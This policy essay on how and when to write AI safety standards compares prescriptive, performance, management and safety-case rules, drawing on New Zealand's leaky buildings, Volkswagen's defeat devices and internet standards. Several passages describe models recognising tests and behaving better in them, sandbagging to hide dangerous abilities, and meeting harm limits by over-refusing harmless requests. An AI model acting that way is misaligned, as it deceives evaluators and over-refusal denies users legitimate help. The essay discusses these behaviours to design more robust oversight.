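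Firms may also have good reasons to delay adopting a standard. *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards* (Delaney and Driouchi, 2024) models two firms that each want their own standard to win, with uncertain profits and adoption costs they can't fully recover. Once a firm has accepted its rival's standard, it should adopt only when the expected benefits reach *β*/(*β* − 1) times the cost, where *β* is above 1 and falls as uncertainty rises. With 5% interest and 1% expected growth, the benefits must be 2.2 times the cost at 20% yearly volatility and 3.9 times at 40%. Few firms will therefore voluntarily adopt a standard that is merely worth its cost.

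*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, wait, or pay for a small pilot. The pilot is useful only if it improves what the company can do when it decides later. Suppose a standards committee could run a trial version of its test that costs 2, gives protection worth 4 a year for 18 months, and reveals the right choice. The trial would produce a net gain of 4, compared with a loss of 9 from fixing the original test and a gain of 3 from fixing the restructured one. This advantage would disappear if regulators started citing the trial version.

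### The "evidence dilemma" in AI policy

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI changes quickly, while evidence about new risks and ways of reducing them is often slow to appear. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. AI policymakers call this problem the "evidence dilemma". One of the report's examples is a threshold for training compute, which doesn't count the extra computing power that developers now use when a model answers.

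The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't say which mistake is worse. It covers measures in China, the European Union and the United States that are meant to produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It describes many of the new legal requirements as too recent to assess in detail.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took up the same dilemma and argued that carefully designed policy can speed up the science it depends on. In the break-even rule, such a policy raises *r*, the chance of learning something during the wait, and may shorten *T*.

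Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. For each risk, the company either works on safeguards now or defers that work until it knows more about the relevant abilities. A standards committee can do the same for each clause, so one unsettled test doesn't have to delay the rest of the standard.

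### The arguments for acting early and for waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a lack of evidence is often a reason to act. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify delaying substantive rules, but say it makes process rules more urgent.

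Casper and colleagues argue against waiting mainly because it doesn't produce neutral evidence. Developers choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes deceived and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers could learn little from the episode. Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more proof to delay regulation.

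Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks, documenting security and reporting incidents. Suppose a reporting duty brings 2 units of benefit a year, has a 30% chance of being badly designed and would cost 3 units to change. Adopting it now rather than in 18 months gains 3 units against an expected cost of 0.9, not counting what the committee would learn from the reports about other clauses. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible. That may be too generous, since forms can also be hard to change once many firms have built software around them, but the downside is small compared with the cost of replacing a pass mark written into law.

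*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) also favours early work on some standards. It draws four lessons from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet, one of which is to establish definitions and measurement standards early.

On the other side, in an article quoted by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors call for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article didn't list, which is a reason to read it carefully but doesn't refute its argument. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz would keep existing rules until researchers understand what risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on evidence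 and science when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

These people were discussing regulation in general, but their case is strongest for standards that set a pass mark on a dangerous-capability test. Competent teams still reach different verdicts on such tests, so *p* is high, and a law that cites a short-lived set of tasks would raise *S*. Casper and colleagues would accept some of this, since a pass mark that blocks a release is a substantive rule.

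The two sides disagree more about disasters that haven't happened yet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, and they oppose basing policy on those estimates. If they are right, a committee can't tell whether *q* is above or below 0.09 of a percentage point. But it still has to decide, and waiting means acting as though *q* were below that figure.

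## Choosing between prescribed methods, performance tests and management duties

The break-even rule assumes fixed values for the chance of error and the cost of switching, but a committee can change both by writing the requirement differently. Suppose it wants developers to stop their models from helping anyone make a chemical weapon. It could write that requirement in three ways.

- As a prescriptive standard: "A separate program shall screen every request and every answer, and block any that would help someone to make a chemical weapon."
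- As a performance standard: "Outside testers shall obtain usable instructions in no more than one attempt in 1,000."
- As a management standard: "Before each release, the developer shall assess how the model could help someone to make a chemical weapon, choose safeguards, and record its reasons."

An auditor can easily check compliance with the prescriptive clause by seeing whether a screening program is running, but the clause goes out of date if attackers learn to get past such programs or developers find something better. The performance clause lets developers change their safeguards freely, provided the test is sound. The management clause would still make sense for a model that works quite differently from today's, but a developer could comply with it by filing a careless assessment.

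### Means, ends and the size of the problem

Scholars have proposed dozens of ways to classify rules. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 US National Academies report on high-hazard industries, reduces them to two distinctions. A rule can require a means (such as an action or a piece of equipment) or an end (a result), and it can address one cause of the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). The scheme adapts earlier work by Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania law professor who sat on the report's committee.

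| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| One cause or step | Prescriptive rule: install a particular type of valve | Performance rule: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit |
| The whole risk | Management rule: set up and run a safety management programme | General duty or liability: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

A general duty works mainly through the threat of penalties after something goes wrong. It gives testers nothing specific to check beforehand, so it isn't much use as a technical standard, though it may give firms a reason to follow one.

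The label "performance-based" is especially confusing. Some regulators apply it to management rules, which don't require any particular level of performance. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, notes that writers have also used it for regulation by broad principles. Committee members who all ask for a performance-based standard may therefore want different documents. Drafting one sample clause in each form would reveal these differences early.

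### The usual case for performance standards

Firms generally know more about their products than regulators do. A performance standard that limits a car's tailpipe emissions lets the manufacturer adjust the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or fit a pollution control device, whichever costs least. Coglianese describes the appeal of this flexibility in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review). Bill Clinton told US agencies to specify performance objectives where they could, George W. Bush's regulatory office called performance standards "generally superior", and Barack Obama reaffirmed the preference.

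Trade law also favors performance requirements, because a rule that prescribes a design can shut out foreign products that work just as well. The Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires governments to write technical regulations "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. An annexed code of practice applies the same principle to standards bodies.

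A committee worried about timing may prefer a standard that doesn't prescribe a method, because the committee then doesn't need to know which method is best. That lowers the chance of choosing wrongly, and firms can adopt a better method without waiting for a revision. According to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, prescriptive rules may not fit some firms, may go out of date or may keep out useful inventions in industries where technology is varied or changing fast.

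A prescribed method can also fail from the start. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) discusses a rule that bans AI developers from using race as a variable. A model can still discriminate by learning from variables that correlate with race, such as postal codes, and the ban may prevent developers from finding and correcting the bias. A limit on the difference in outcomes between groups would address the harm more directly.

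These arguments assume that firms will achieve the result the standard asks for. In New Zealand and in the car industry, they didn't.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a performance-based code, which took effect on 1 January 1993. The government hoped the change would increase innovation and productivity. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that builders could propose an "alternative solution" if tests, expert advice and comparisons with approved documents indicated that it would meet the code.

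Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand from the mid-1990s. They had no eaves, and often had walls clad in stucco or plastered polystyrene, with no gap behind the cladding for water to drain. From 1995, builders often used untreated timber for the frames. Wind-driven rain got in through cracks and joints, was trapped, and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. Their central forecast was 42,000 homes and a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

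The damage resulted from a series of decisions. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, describe how the industry gradually removed one defence against moisture after another, each time for a different reason. Even the people who warned about particular changes did not foresee their combined effect. Something similar could happen to an AI system if one team trains a model less strictly to refuse dangerous requests because it expects a filter to catch them, and another team later loosens the filter because it expects the model to refuse them. Performance tests therefore have to cover the whole system, and testers need to repeat them after each change.

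The code's objective was clear enough, but rot takes years to show, so councils and private certifiers had little evidence for judging whether a new design would stay dry. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code, and to confusion over who was responsible for spotting failures. By the time the failures emerged, many of the builders' companies no longer existed, so councils and taxpayers paid much of the cost.

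The government moved back towards prescription in 2004. Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative.

The episode is weaker evidence against performance standards than it seems from the NZ$11.3 billion figure, which Layton points out is a repair bill and not the net cost of changing the rules. Converting it to 1991 prices halves it to NZ$5.6 billion, and Layton's further adjustments bring the net cost to about NZ$1.4 billion, according to Zuccollo and Hensen. A productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset that, so the country may even have gained overall. But the owners of rotten houses lost money, and Zuccollo and Hensen argue that a regime with no plan for large, concentrated losses can't last politically. An AI standard that works well on average could be abandoned for the same reason after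 one disaster.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Unlike the leaky buildings case, the Volkswagen case involved cheating. The company's diesel cars had to meet a US pollution limit in a laboratory test, and their software made the engine run cleanly when it detected the test equipment. On the road, the engine switched to a mode that favoured power and fuel economy, and emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount. The deception lasted nearly seven years, until 2015, and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company (Coglianese and Nash, *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*).

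In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy-duty truck engines, which had programmed their engines to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads used in the test. After some time on the open road, the engines changed settings and polluted more. The makers denied installing illegal "defeat devices" but agreed to pay $83 million. By one estimate, the extra pollution was equivalent to adding 65 million cars to the roads, and it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

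US law already banned defeat devices when Volkswagen installed its own. A small non-profit group exposed the company by paying a university researcher to test two of its cars on the road, instead of relying on the standard laboratory test. The road tests cost little compared with the harm they uncovered, and regulators could have run them years earlier.

Firms can also satisfy a test honestly and still defeat its purpose. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese calls one version of this "tunnel vision". American regulators required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Many adults struggled to open them too, so they left the caps off, and children could get at the pills. Early air bags passed tests that used dummies the size of an average man, but killed some children and smaller adults. A limit on dangerous answers from an AI model has the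 same weakness, because a developer could meet it with a model that refuses to help with ordinary chemistry homework. The standard would need a second limit, on how often the model refuses harmless requests.

A performance standard therefore outlasts changes in method only if someone can measure the result early enough to act on it, and if neither the firm nor its product can behave differently in the test than in normal use.

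### Whether AI safety tests meet the conditions

Regulators can often use performance tests for AI with a narrow job. Coglianese and Crum would expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes. Such tests can be very precise. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes European specifications for HIV and COVID-19 diagnostic tests. The specifications set the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should carry them out, and the scores needed to pass.

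General-purpose models are harder to measure because people use them for so many things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, since what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the product built around it. Developers also have not settled what result they are aiming for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 companies it examined below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

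Even a well-defined limit takes a lot of testing to verify. To be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts in which it gives none. Automated attackers can make that many attempts, but hiring human chemists to do it would be very expensive.

The second condition is in more doubt, because models increasingly recognise tests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned, and exploit loopholes in them. Suppose a model gives dangerous help at a rate *f* in normal use. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate is

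*m* = (1 − *a*) × *f*

With *f* at 1% and *a* at 95%, the measured rate is 0.05%. The model passes a limit of 0.1%, although its real rate is ten times that limit. To enforce the 0.1% limit on the real rate, testers would have to require a measured rate of 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 attempts without a failure instead of 3,000. They would also need to know *a*, which is hard to estimate if the model doesn't reveal what it has noticed. For Volkswagen's cars, *a* was close to 1, so no number of laboratory tests would have helped.

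Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to cheat, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without any developer intending it. A ban on deliberate cheating would therefore not be enough. The standard would have to require evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use.

The nearest equivalent to a road test is a test that looks like ordinary use. Outside testers can open customer accounts and mix their attempts with everyday requests, or evaluators can build test cases from real conversations after removing personal details. They can then compare the failure rate with that of the official test. A large gap would show that the official test is unreliable, but a small gap would not prove that it is reliable, since the model might recognise both as tests.

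A model can hide a dangerous ability during a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". This is another reason to trust a high score more than a low one. The committee can let a high score trigger stronger safeguards, but a low score shouldn't be enough to exempt a developer from them.

### Management standards and compliance on paper

Many AI standards are about management partly because AI systems are hard to test. Pouget and Zuhdi compare a machine-learning system to a human body. Engineers can check an engine or a conventional program part by part, but they have to test most AI systems from the outside. Standards writers have therefore concentrated on governance, transparency and human control, and stayed vague about technical requirements. When the European Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail.

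ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international example. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, audit itself and keep improving. An outside certifier can confirm that this management system is in place. These duties don't depend on what a model can do, so they should go out of date slowly. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 mainly addresses narrow AI systems and that such standards largely predate frontier AI. The duty to assess risks still applies to a frontier model, but the guidance on how to do it may not help much.

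Coglianese and Crum think management rules suit AI best. They prefer regulatory "leashes", which let a technology move in new directions under human oversight, to the popular idea of "guardrails", which work only if the regulator already knows what path the technology will take. Their argument is strongest for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance, and they do not claim that every AI product needs management rules.

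The line between the two is less clear than the metaphor suggests. Coglianese and Crum cite the EU AI Act's rule on the "statistical properties" of training data as a guardrail, but Pouget and Zuhdi cite it as an example of deliberately open-ended law because it requires only "appropriate" properties. The standard that fills in the details will largely determine whether the rule becomes a prescription, a performance limit or a management duty.

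A firm can comply fully with management rules and still be unsafe. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that these rules don't require firms to show any reduction in the risk of a major accident, which would be hard to demonstrate because such accidents are rare. The rules' success depends on how well the firm can plan and how well the regulator can audit it. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found gaps in accountability in building, food and nuclear safety when regulators moved from prescribing actions to overseeing systems or results. May also warned of subtle forms of capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee.

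One of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows how human oversight can exist in name only. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was. The company had put a human driver in the car to take over in such cases, but the driver was allegedly watching television on a phone.

An auditor can make it harder to comply only on paper by examining decisions instead of documents. For example, the auditor could pick three recent releases at random and ask what changed because of each risk assessment. If none of the assessments led to a delay or an added safeguard, either the models were very safe or nobody was using the assessments. The auditor can also plant a fault, such as a false report of a serious incident, and see whether it reaches the person responsible for acting on it.

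Management duties may still be worth setting early because, like reporting duties, they are usually easier to correct than a pass mark. If firms comply only on paper, though, the duties may provide almost no protection, in which case the paperwork isn't worth requiring.

### How companies' own frameworks scored

Company safety frameworks are management standards that developers write for themselves. Stelling and colleagues give the most detailed account of what these frameworks promise. In December 2025 they published scores for 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score on every criterion, with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

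Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice found on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
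| Risk identification: finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: limits and how to measure them | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the largest gap between typical and best practice, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, but Anthropic scored 75%, so the requirement is practical. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which banks and airlines have had for decades. A committee deciding what to fix first could standardise both now. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39%, which suggests that developers do not yet have good methods to copy.

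Many frameworks left the important decisions open. Companies said they "may consider" pausing development, or promised to develop safeguards later without saying what these would be. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear explanation. Vague promises may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but they also protect the company. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, so a developer that promises less risks fewer fines.

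The percentages need careful interpretation. All the researchers did the work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write. Another team could choose different criteria or weights. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They scored whether a commitment was present in the document, without judging its quality or whether the company kept it. A careful developer that publishes little would therefore score badly, and any developer could raise its score by rewriting its framework. If regulators rewarded high scores, they would create another test that firms could pass without changing their practices.

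### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The National Academies classify rules requiring safety cases as management rules because the firm does its own analysis. Safety cases are worth treating as a fourth form, though, because a firm can meet an ordinary management standard by following a process, while with a safety case it must persuade a reviewer that the system is safe enough. Britain's offshore oil and gas regulator chose safety cases because accidents on large platforms can have many interacting causes that separate rules would miss.

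For a frontier model, the top claim might be that releasing it will not noticeably increase the risk of a chemical attack. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers typically use to support such a claim. Developers making an inability argument claim that the model can't give useful help, and they rely on tests of dangerous abilities. Those making a control argument accept that the model might be able to help, but claim that safeguards such as filters and account checks would prevent the harm. Those making an alignment argument claim that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

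Listing the smaller claims behind each argument shows how many must be true. If a case depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. A developer can strengthen the case by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the same claims. A second control argument would add much less if both assumed that the model doesn't recognise tests.

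UL 4600 applies this approach to autonomous vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published it in April 2020. The developer must write a safety case that addresses the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes, but the standard doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a number of test miles. An assessor independent of the development team then reviews the case. The developer must also choose measurements to check whether the claims in the case still hold once the vehicle is in use. For example, if the developer claims in the case that the vehicle almost never fails to detect a pedestrian, it must keep counting those failures.

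An AI standard modelled on UL 4600 could last for years, because the committee would only have to update the list of hazards. The safety cases written under it would expire much sooner. An inability argument fails when a new model has the ability that earlier models lacked, and a control argument that relies on monitoring becomes weaker if models stop showing their reasoning. Developers would have to rewrite their safety cases for each major model and whenever measurements contradicted them.

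Safety cases also put a heavy burden on reviewers. The developer chooses the evidence and wants to show that the system is safe, and a long, well-organised document can look more convincing than it is. A reviewer needs the skill to find hazards the developer left out and the authority to reject the case. If few reviewers have both, a committee that requires safety cases from every developer will mostly get documents that nobody has examined properly.

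### Matching the form to what is known

A standard rarely needs to take only one form. A National Academies committee found that regulators tend to combine management rules with narrower ones. American pipeline regulation shows how the choice can depend on what is known about each hazard. Engineers understand how steel pipes corrode and have a treatment that works almost everywhere, so regulators prescribe it. Too much pressure can split a pipe, but the limit depends on the steel type, wall thickness and manufacturing method, so regulators set a formula for the maximum pressure and let operators choose the design. The danger from people digging near a pipe varies by place, so operators must write their own prevention plans and join a service that people call before they dig.

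The capacity of firms matters too. When the US pipeline regulator extended management rules to hundreds of small gas utilities, many complained that they didn't have the engineers to write the required plans and would rather be told what to do. Large offshore companies preferred the flexibility of management rules. A committee made up mostly of big AI developers may therefore choose a management standard that suits its members but that smaller firms struggle to meet. The committee could offer small firms a prescribed set of safeguards as an alternative.

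The table applies the same reasoning to AI. A committee can use the readiness test to decide which row a clause belongs in.

| State of knowledge | Suitable form | AI example | What to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is well understood and one remedy works for nearly everyone | Prescriptive standard | Access controls and logging to protect model weights | A better method appears and the text blocks it |
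| Testers can measure the result in time, and the product can't tell the test from normal use | Performance standard | Stopping distance of an AI-assisted brake | Firms meet the limit by sacrificing something it doesn't measure |
| The risk depends on how each firm builds and uses its models, and no agreed measure exists | Management standard | A named executive who must approve each release, and an internal audit | Compliance on paper |
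| The harm could be severe, and several kinds of evidence exist but none is enough alone | Safety case | Release of a model that might help someone to make a chemical weapon | Reviewers who lack the skill or authority to reject a weak argument |
| Too little is known to choose a safeguard, a limit or a process | Duty to keep records and report incidents | Unexpected behaviour by AI agents working together | Reports that nobody analyses |

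## Separating the lasting parts of a standard from the parts that change

A standard may contain a duty to test, a set of thresholds and a list of test tasks, which go out of date at different rates. Suppose the duty stays valid for ten years, the thresholds for two and the tasks for one. If all three are in one document that takes two years to revise, the committee can never keep the tasks current, and every attempt reopens clauses that did not need to change. Putting them in separate documents lets the committee leave the duty alone while other people replace the tasks every year.

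Engineers call this modular design. The parts connect at a few agreed points, called interfaces, and people can replace one part without changing the others as long as the interface stays the same. Gaynor and Bradner argued for replaceable parts on theoretical grounds, but the internet's standards provide some data.

### How modular the internet's standards are

Engineers picture the internet as a stack of layers, each with its own job, such as finding a route for data or displaying a web page. Simcoe (2015), in *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet*, sorted the standards of the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium into six layers and counted how often the standards cited each other, which is a rough sign of how much they depend on each other.

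Simcoe found that 89% of citations went to a standard in the same layer or a neighbouring one. With six layers, 16 of the 36 possible pairs of citing and cited layers are the same layer or neighbours, so citing at random would have produced only 44%. The count leaves out citations within a single working group. Including them would have made the internet look even more modular.

Simcoe also estimated that standards are, on average, 3.5 years old when cited from the same working group, 6.7 years old when cited from the rest of the layer and 8.9 years old when cited from other layers. Engineers have to design closely linked parts together, but they can build on a stable interface years later. A committee could therefore publish a duty to test before anyone has written the best tests, provided it has settled how the tests will connect to the duty.

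Modularity also makes it easier for small contributors to take part. Simcoe counted 1,299 organisations that had helped write IETF documents, only 43 of which had worked on ten or more. Those 43 were much more likely to join a new working group in a layer where they already had experience. Similarly, a biology laboratory could help maintain a set of biological test tasks without following every argument about audit rules.

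Simcoe's 89% figure excludes standards for security and network operations, because these interact with every layer. Simcoe concluded that some properties of a system can't be confined to one module. The safety of an AI system is probably one of them, so even when a standard is divided into lasting and changing parts, the lasting part should require tests of the whole system.

Modular design also has drawbacks. A committee has to choose the interfaces before it knows which will work, and the most heavily used interfaces become hard to change, as IPv4 did. Simcoe could not compare the internet with a less modular one, so the study doesn't prove that modularity caused the internet's success.

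### Version numbers, registries and extension points

A **version number** identifies the edition of a part, but it helps only if people know what to do with a number they don't recognise. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, give the example of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Its first version required devices to discard any message with a different version number. The devices did so, and later versions spread without much trouble. An AI standard could be just as clear about test reports. It could, for example, require regulators to accept results from a new test set immediately and results from the old one for another 90 days.

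A **registry** is a public list that a standard refers to, so that people can add entries without publishing a new edition of the standard. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority keeps such lists for internet standards. *IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (Cotton, 2017) describes policies for adding entries that range from accepting any properly completed request to requiring an IETF standards document. One list can use several policies. In a TLS list of certificate types, for example, assigning numbers 0 to 63 requires a standards document, assigning 64 to 223 requires a public specification and an expert's approval, and anyone can use 224 to 255 privately.

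Cotton advises authors to choose the least strict registration policy that will work. If registration is too difficult, people stop registering, and the list no longer matches what they use. Cotton accepts stricter review for lists that affect security, such as lists of acceptable encryption algorithms. A list of AI safety tests would need similar care. The IETF's *IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (2026), a draft update, also tells authors to state clearly who controls later changes to a registry.

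A registry can list an entry without endorsing it. *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2025) uses three labels for TLS entries: recommended, discouraged, and a neutral label for entries that the IETF has not evaluated. Giving or removing a "recommended" or "discouraged" label requires a standards document with expert review, or approval from the IETF's steering group. The update marked dozens of old encryption options as discouraged without changing the TLS protocol. A registry of AI tests that used the same labels could accept new entries quickly while making it harder for developers to present a listing as official approval.

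An **extension point** is a place that designers leave open for later additions, such as a spare field in a form. Thomson and Pauly argue that extension points keep working only if people use them. TLS lets a browser name the server it wants, and the designers allowed for several types of name. But they standardised only the domain name, and software now handles the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding other types. New kinds of email header line, by contrast, appear so often that mail software has to cope with ones it doesn't recognise.

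*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) compares an unused extension point to a joint that has rusted shut. GREASE keeps extension points usable by having browsers include random, meaningless values in their opening messages. A correctly built server ignores these values, but a faulty one fails to connect, so its maker learns of the fault before it spreads. Thomson and Pauly caution that dummy values exercise only a small part of what a real change would require, and that GREASE has little proven success beyond TLS.

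The maintainers of an AI test set could get a similar effect by replacing a few tasks every quarter, even if the set has not saturated. Regulators and auditors would then get used to changes. But Thomson and Pauly's methods mostly assume that people block changes by accident. A developer whose models pass the old test may block a change on purpose, so the standard also has to give somebody the authority to make it.

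### Who should write which part

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about what formal standards bodies can do for advanced AI. They spoke to people who write standards, people in government and business who adopt them, and people at competing organisations. They wanted this range partly because standards-makers have an interest in more standards. One interviewee said that to some standards-makers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered ...".

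The study's test case was fairness in large language models. Researchers know a good deal about bias in programs with one narrow task, such as sorting job applications, because they can count the results for each group. A language model is harder to assess because it produces text, serves many purposes and changes often. ISO and IEC published a specification on treating bias in 2024, but it doesn't focus on language models.

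Interviewees thought the formal bodies had strong reputations and sound procedures, but they also described four obstacles. One was that few companies adopted AI standards, partly because so many organisations were publishing similar documents. Another was that committees settle disagreements on technical grounds, whereas fairness depends on values and national law. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the United Kingdom to deploy a standard based on a common American test for discrimination.

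Participation was also uneven. SC 42 had 45 participating countries, but civil society groups, small firms and poorer countries often lacked the time and money to contribute. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some large technology companies had experts on several national committees, while OpenAI and some other AI developers were largely absent. The last obstacle was the committees' slow pace, which efforts to include more people had made worse because newcomers sometimes reopened nearly settled questions.

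Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for internet standards. They rejected this because AI safety standards, unlike internet protocols, need outside pressure to be adopted, and the formal bodies already work with regulators and certifiers. They also considered faster procedures within ISO, but thought these would still be too slow and could weaken the scrutiny that gives ISO standards their authority.

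They concluded that formal bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, meaning established problems and general processes, and that faster organisations should write the "leading-edge" specifications, such as detailed methods for testing new models. They also concluded that the two groups should work as partners.

The interviews are useful evidence about committees that outsiders rarely see, but Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that fairness is typical of all AI issues. Their findings on speed apply well to dangerous-capability tests. Their findings on values apply less well, since governments broadly agree that a model shouldn't help someone make nerve gas, although they may disagree about how much risk to accept. The study also can't show that the proposed partnerships would work, because few exist.

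There are three main objections to dividing the work this way.

- **Weaker scrutiny.** A small body is fast because it consults fewer people, so a mistake in its test could reach every developer within weeks. The formal standard can reduce this danger by requiring a second team to repeat each test before it counts.
- **Capture by companies.** The newer organisations work closely with AI developers, and some of them are industry groups. Moving the details out of the formal committee could give companies more control over the most important decisions. Large companies already have considerable influence in formal committees, so keeping everything at ISO wouldn't solve the problem either.
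- **Overlapping documents.** Interviewees already felt overwhelmed by the number of options, and a developer can pick whichever document is easiest to satisfy. The formal standard should therefore name one registry of accepted tests.

The objection about industry capture is the most serious, because setting a threshold means deciding how much danger the public should accept, even though it can look like a technical detail. A body that acts quickly can supply the evidence, but people outside the industry should control the decision.

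The table shows one way to divide the work between organisations. Roberts and Ziosi report that MLCommons has a formal liaison with ISO/IEC's AI committees, but the government institutes' relationships with standards bodies appear weak.

| Organisation | Best suited to | What it should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, through SC 42 | Definitions, the duty to test, rules on independence, and requirements that certifiers can check | Individual test tasks |
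| Government AI security institutes | Tests that need confidential knowledge or access to unreleased models | How much risk the public should accept |
| MLCommons, an engineering consortium | Public benchmarks and scoring software | Whether a score makes a model safe enough to release |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers | Reports on what developers have tried and what worked | Thresholds for its own members |

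*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards such as ISO 31000, and found that the two have complementary weaknesses. The company frameworks had specific thresholds for dangerous abilities but often didn't explain why the company had chosen them, or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards call for that reasoning, but they are abstract and committees update them slowly. A standard can require the reasoning in its lasting part and keep the thresholds somewhere easier to change.

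### A divided standard for dangerous-capability tests

Suppose a committee is writing a standard on testing models for dangerous abilities. It could divide the standard as follows.

| Part | Contents | Who may change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The duty to test; testers who are independent of the team that built the model; records of the model version, tools, number of attempts and results | The standards committee, by its ordinary vote | Two to three years |
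| Annex of thresholds | The results that trigger stronger safeguards, with a reason for each | A panel appointed by the committee, with developers in a minority | Three months, including 30 days for public comment |
| Test set | Tasks, instructions and scoring software | A government AI security institute, after a second laboratory has checked the change | Two to six weeks; same-day removal of a leaked task |

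The committee should publish the thresholds separately or have another body maintain them, rather than put them in an ordinary ISO annex. ISO treats a binding annex as part of the standard, so changing one number would take a formal amendment, like the one SC 42 has been working on for its AI vocabulary since 2023. ISO already does something similar for its two-letter country codes, which a maintenance agency updates between editions of the standard.

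The core should refer to the current thresholds and test set without naming a dated version. This gives the panel and the institute a lot of power, since they can change the requirements for developers without a vote of the full committee. To limit that power, the committee could keep the right to reject any change within 30 days.

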